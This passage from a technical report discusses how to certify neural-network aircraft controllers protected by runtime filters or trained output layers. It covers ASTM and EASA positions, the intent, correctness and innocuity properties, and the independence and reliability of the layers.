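Brat and Pai also disagree with ASTM about the network. They recommend always assuring the function that a filter protects, because the two may interact in hazardous ways that nobody foresaw. EASA's initial position seems at least as strict. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it does not allow a lower assurance level simply because a learned component is part of a larger system. If EASA applies this to filters, the draft standard would still not cover a level A network, even one with a perfect filter.

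A filter on a network's commands makes a good case for relaxing some of the network's assurance requirements. If the filter keeps the aircraft above the altitude floor for every possible command, an error in the network cannot take the aircraft below it. But the network can still cause any accident that the filter's rules omit, so it needs assurance against those.

### What a manufacturer would have to show

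Paul and colleagues organise their argument around three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative basis for approving software. *Intent* means that the written requirements describe the right behaviour. *Correctness* means that the product meets those requirements under foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means that anything in the product beyond those requirements does no unacceptable harm. These properties also help identify the difficult part of each approach to a neural controller.

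| Approach | Requirement | Main evidence | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | good performance in a stated range of conditions | data records and test results | that no rare command is dangerous |
| Formal verification | a property for all inputs in a region | a proof for these weights | safety outside the property, and everything again after retraining |
| Runtime filter | the aircraft stays in a given set of states | a proof about the set, and tests of the code | that the model, sensors and timing match the proof |
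| Output layer | every command obeys a given formula | algebra, and tests of the code | the same as for a filter, and that one fault cannot disable both network and layer |

Correctness is the easiest part to show for a filter or an output layer. For the sinking aircraft, the upward acceleration must be at least a(1 − αh/v). An engineer can trace each line of code to this requirement and test commands above, below and exactly at the limit. An ordinary review should find that the code needs a separate case for level flight, because the formula divides by the sink speed. None of this work depends on the network's weights. An iterative layer needs more work, because the engineer must also bound its remaining error and its running time.

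Intent is much harder to show, because tests of the code cannot reveal a wrong requirement. The code would pass every test with a = 5 m/s² even if ice had reduced the real value to 4. Min and Azizan's version of the sixth ACAS Xu property would also have passed, although it prevented a turn when two aircraft were flying straight at each other. The proof that a set is control invariant, the accuracy of the model and the limits on sensor error therefore belong in the safety assessment of the whole aircraft. Brat and Pai recommend verifying that the recovery function is safe from any state in which the monitor may activate it. The backup-set theorem proves this only for the aircraft as modeled.

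A filter can also violate innocuity by intervening when it should not. If the altimeter reads far too low, the filter may command a sudden pull-up into the path of another aircraft, when the network alone might have flown on safely.

### Independence of a layer trained with the network

Brat and Pai recommend that a monitor be as independent as possible of the function it observes, and that it keep working under conditions that make the function fail. An output layer normally runs in the same program as the network, on the same processor and with the same sensor data, so a crash stops both and a frozen altimeter gives both the wrong altitude. A separate filter can have its own processor and sensors.

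Training can weaken the separation further. In CAffNet and PoSafeNet, the layer enforces a limit that depends on trained weights, so the limit needs a separate proof. PS2-RL raises a similar question because its backup controller is learned and ASTM requires an assured recovery function. The layer simulates each backup manoeuvre before relying on it, and an assessor would have to accept that check in place of assurance for the backup network.

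When a network has learned to depend on its layer, as the PS2-RL quadrotor did, the layer must also be more reliable. If a network needed a vital correction once an hour, a limit of one accident per million hours would mean the layer could fail at most once in a million corrections. Demonstrating that reliability by testing alone would take about three million successful interventions.

A designer can keep the performance benefit of training with a layer and add a separate filter behind it. The filter would rarely have to act, and it would protect against crashes and coding errors in the layer. It would not protect against a wrong safe set if both components used the same one, so the filter should have its own model and sensors where possible. The layer's limit should also be slightly stricter than the filter's, so that rounding in the layer does not make a switching filter start an unnecessary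 recovery. If the filter requires at least 2.5 m/s², the layer could enforce 2.55 m/s².
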